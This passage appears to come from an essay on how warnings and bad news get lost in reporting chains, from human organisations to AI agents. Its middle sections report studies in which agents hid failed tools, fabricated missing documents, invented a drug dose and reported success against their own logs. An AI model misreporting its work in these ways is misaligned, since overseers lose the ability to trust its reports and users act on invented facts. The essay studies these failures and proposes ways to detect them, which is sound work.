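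*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes the least artificial of these experiments. Researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. So people can be reluctant to forward bad news even to a stranger, though the effect depends on the message and perhaps on the place.

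### From strangers to employees

None of these experiments can show how much bad news an organisation loses. An employee may have a duty to report, a superior who decides whether she is promoted, and good reason to think the truth will come out anyway. Some of these would make her more willing to speak than a student with a fake test score, and others less. Unlike the news about Glenn Lester's life, a safety report often concerns a fault in the sender's own work, which gives her another reason to stay quiet. The US officers who certified training that had not taken place were in that position.

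Studies of reporting to superiors go back almost as far. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) reviews work by Athanassiades (1973) and by Roberts and O'Reilly (1974), which linked distortion in upward communication to the sender's ambition, security and trust, and to how much authority the structure gave superiors. Those studies also suggested that people were particularly reluctant to give superiors negative information. Direct evidence that hierarchy itself causes silence was more limited. In a 2003 survey, 40 employees cited hierarchical structure as a reason for silence in 20% of the cases they mentioned.

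Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested this in a real firm. Some economists expected managers with more superiors to pass more information up, because each superior is another chance to catch a mistake. Organisational psychologists expected these managers to pass less up, because they would fear criticism or feel they had no control over what happened next.

The firm made consumer goods and employed about 50,000 people in 66 countries. In 2006 it invited all of them to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether it was useful locally, useful across the business, both or neither. Superiors saw only the ideas marked as useful across the business. Nobody checked a manager's decision to mark an idea as irrelevant.

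Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 evaluations of ideas by middle managers. The managers approved about half of the ideas and sent roughly two thirds of those upward, so about one in three reached a superior. The study scored the steepness of each business unit's hierarchy from the number of subdivisions at each layer and the layer's rank, and controlled for the idea's category and length, the unit's size and several manager characteristics. Managers in steeper hierarchies sent fewer ideas upward. The coefficient was −0.015 per point of steepness, with a standard error of 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Steepness had no visible effect when managers judged whether an idea was useful locally, a decision that no superior would review.

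That contrast is the strongest part of the evidence, because a manager who was just harsher would have rejected more local ideas as well. The biggest weakness is that the firm had only three main units, so some other difference between them could account for the result, even though their managers read thousands of ideas. The final comparison also includes only 110 managers. The study concerns promising ideas rather than bad news, and a manager may treat a packaging suggestion very differently from a report of a gas leak.

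Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran a laboratory experiment with 60 students to find out why managers held ideas back. In each of 40 rounds, a student played an employee who had to judge ten ideas of uncertain quality, with enough money to establish the exact quality of six. The student then chose which ideas to send to one or two simulated superiors, who could each check only a couple. Students were much less willing to send ideas upward when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism played only a minor role.

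The model behind the experiment represents lack of control as a charge for every idea that the employee passes upward, which stands for the administrative trouble that follows. The students may therefore have been responding to the burden of reporting more than to any feeling of powerlessness. Either explanation suggests that an organisation can help fairly easily, by cutting the paperwork that a report creates or by telling the sender what came of it. However, a 60-person experiment about product ideas is weak grounds for dismissing fear as a reason people don't report, particularly where a report could end someone's career.

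### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Language models can distort a message when they pass it along, even though they have no career incentive to do so. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used 150 passages from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts).

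In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation through Thai, the slabs had only damaged the car. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. By round 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The text stayed fluent throughout, so someone who read only the last version would have had no reason to doubt it.

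Mohamed and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by having another model break each new version into separate claims and check them against the original. The average loss depended heavily on the language and the model. With news stories, the share of claims that the original supported fell by 0.4 percentage points a round when Llama 3.1 8B translated through French, and by 1.8 points through Thai. With Mistral 7B, it fell by 0.7 points through French and 3.8 points through Thai.

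These results are also a rare check on the assumption that each round loses the same share of claims. In the most complex chain, two models took turns translating each text through four languages and back into English. The original supported only 5.4% of the claims after 10 rounds and still supported 4% after 100, so nearly all the loss came early. At a constant rate, a fall to 5.4% after 10 rounds would mean that each round kept about 75% of the claims, which would leave practically nothing after 100. The remaining claims may have been too general to go wrong.

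Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, translations through French became slightly less accurate in the first two rounds and then stabilised. Stricter prompts, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, also preserved more of the original.

The experiment is a poor guide to the size of the loss in 2026, because a company's reporting chain might have five steps rather than 100, and current models are far more capable than the ones tested, which had seven to nine billion parameters. On the other hand, the task was to keep everything, whereas a summariser has to leave most of the text out. The test of factual claims wouldn't count an omission as an error, because it checks only what remains. Mohamed and colleagues also tried a chain of rephrasing, which is closer to what happens when staff or models redraft a report. Accuracy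 declined more steadily in that chain and showed no clear sign of levelling off by round 100.

### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

A summary can overstate a finding in a way that a list of its facts would hardly reveal. For example, a researcher reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 patients over six weeks, and the summary says that the drug lowers blood pressure. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't learn how many patients there were, how long the trial lasted, or that there was only one trial.

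Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for overgeneralisation by comparing 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than those in the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

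This is close to uncertainty absorption by a machine, because the summary keeps the inference and drops its conditions. The equivalent in a safety report would be shortening "no misuse in the 2% of sessions we read" to "no misuse". A summary could make this mistake and still pass the accuracy check that Anthropic's raters used.

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The newest they tested were from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. Still, given the trend, a company can't assume that a more capable model will be more careful about the limits of a claim. Scientific papers also state their limits more explicitly than an agent's log does, so a summariser working from a log has to infer many of the limits, which is probably harder.

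### Agents that hide their own failures

An agent usually writes the first report on its own work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether those reports mention failures. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing, such as a tool for opening files, and never encouraged the agents to lie.

Their definition compares the agent's report with its trajectory. Let Φ be 1 if a record indicates that the agent achieved its goal and 0 if it doesn't. An agent deceives upward when

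Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trajectory, goal)

which can happen only if the report indicates success and the trajectory shows failure. The definition doesn't require any intention to mislead. A model that carelessly filled a gap with a guess would count, as long as it did not tell the user.

The table shows how often agents hid the problem, with 40 tasks of each kind.

| What was wrong | What counted as hiding it | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
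|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | Answering without mentioning this | 62.5% | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answering without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| The file would not open, but one with a similar name would | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| The agent had no tool to download a document | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% | 97.5% |
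| The document to download did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0.0% | 82.5% |

In the last group of tasks, agents wrote a fake version of the missing document in 45% of cases and saved it without any hint that it was synthetic. In one medical task, the agent's log recorded that it had found no dose for a drug. The agent then chose a number and gave a plausible explanation for it. Anyone who read the log would have seen the problem immediately, but the user received only the answer.

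GPT-5 hid the failure in none of the tasks with a nonexistent document, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's specific efforts against deception. But it hid the failure in 72.5% of cases where the download tool was missing. The two situations are very similar, so a good result on one kind of failure is weak evidence about another.

The figures probably exaggerate how often agents hide failures in ordinary use, because every task contained a failure to hide. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to report that a file would not open. The models date from 2025 or earlier. But broken tools and missing files are common, and the agents hid failures even though nobody put them under pressure.

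*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark published in October, compared agents under neutral conditions with agents that had some inducement to misreport. Deception was more common with the inducement in all three kinds of task. In a cybersecurity example, an agent had to confirm independently that a revocation had taken effect before marking the work complete. Its tools failed, and it correctly noted that the status was unknown and the verification incomplete. But its instructions urged it to proceed and report success, and the conclusion it passed on conflicted with what it had recorded.

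People who keep quiet about bad news may be protecting themselves or the listener. Guo and colleagues suggest that models do it because training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and because a failed tool appears to the agent only as a line of text with no clear consequence. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not retrain any model to see whether the behaviour changed.

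### Remedies for lost and distorted reports

The easiest remedy is to ask for bad news explicitly. Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess or simulate results and to report any anomaly promptly. In a separate test, they removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format. The table gives the share of cases in which agents hid the failure.

| Model | Fixed format | Free format | No instruction to report anomalies | With the instruction |
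|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |

Both changes helped a great deal, but a substantial problem remained after each. Even with the instruction, the best of the three models hid a quarter of its failures. Removing a follow-up task, so that the agent only had to download a document, made it somewhat more likely to report a failed download but no less likely to fabricate the file.

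The result on formats raises a doubt about the common recommendation to give every report a fixed field for uncertainty. Guo and colleagues tested formats that required an answer, not a field for uncertainty, but a field labelled "confidence, 1 to 5" could have the same effect if it led an agent that never opened the file to enter a 3. A form that includes "could not check" as an option and a field for how much of the record the writer read seems more likely to help. An uncertainty field also needs clear definitions, which the Vietnam advisers' confidence ratings lacked.

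Links from a summary to its sources are the most direct answer to uncertainty absorption, because they let a reader check the evidence behind an inference. But links can fail, as they would have with the fabricated documents. A reader who opened the file named in the agent's report would have found support for everything the agent said, because the agent had written the file. Links therefore need to lead to records that the reporter can't edit, such as the system's own log of tool calls. They also help only if readers follow them, and none of these experiments measured how often busy readers do.

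The case for a second reporting route rests mainly on models of organisations. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's approach to simulate dual hierarchies, mentoring and closer ties between superiors and subordinates in organisations with 3 to 11 levels. If one route of five levels delivers a warning 59% of the time, simple arithmetic gives two independent routes an 83% chance of delivering it at least once.

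If both routes begin with the same person, who passes on 90% of warnings, the figure drops to 79%. If she passes on only half, no number of routes above her can deliver more than half. A second route therefore helps most when it starts from the raw record, or at least from a different reader of it.

A result by Calvo et al. on employees who can't predict when someone will check them gives some theoretical support for reading raw records at random. Suppose a manager compares a random 5% of reports with the underlying records, and an employee hides something in one report a week. The chance that the manager picks at least one of those reports within a year is 93%. For an employee who hides something only once, it is 5%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch regular concealment but will probably miss a single instance, even though it may concern the worst event of the year.

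That argument assumes the reporter knows about the checks and cares about the consequences. A language model may do neither, so with models, random reading is more useful for measuring the rate of hidden failures than for deterring them. That rate can then guide the choice of instructions, formats and models.

An organisation can also plant events and check whether leadership hears about them. Guo and colleagues did this on a small scale, using fault injection, a technique borrowed from engineering. They deliberately broke a tool and checked whether the report mentioned the failure. Their benchmark shows that planted faults can expose concealment, but it does not show that regular tests would reduce it.

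To test a whole reporting chain, staff could plant 20 realistic events in the logs and count how many appear in the periodic report. If 12 do, the chain passes on an estimated 60% of such events, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The interval is wide, but most organisations have no estimate at all. Staff could also record the level at which each of the other eight events disappeared. They could then replace Williamson's constant share with a rough figure for each level and see whether one level accounts for most of the loss.

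Planted events measure only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. They also have to look real, because the estimate will be too high if reviewers learn to recognise them or a model treats them differently from ordinary work. Staff would also need to remove every planted event from the real totals, or leadership may respond to an incident that never happened.
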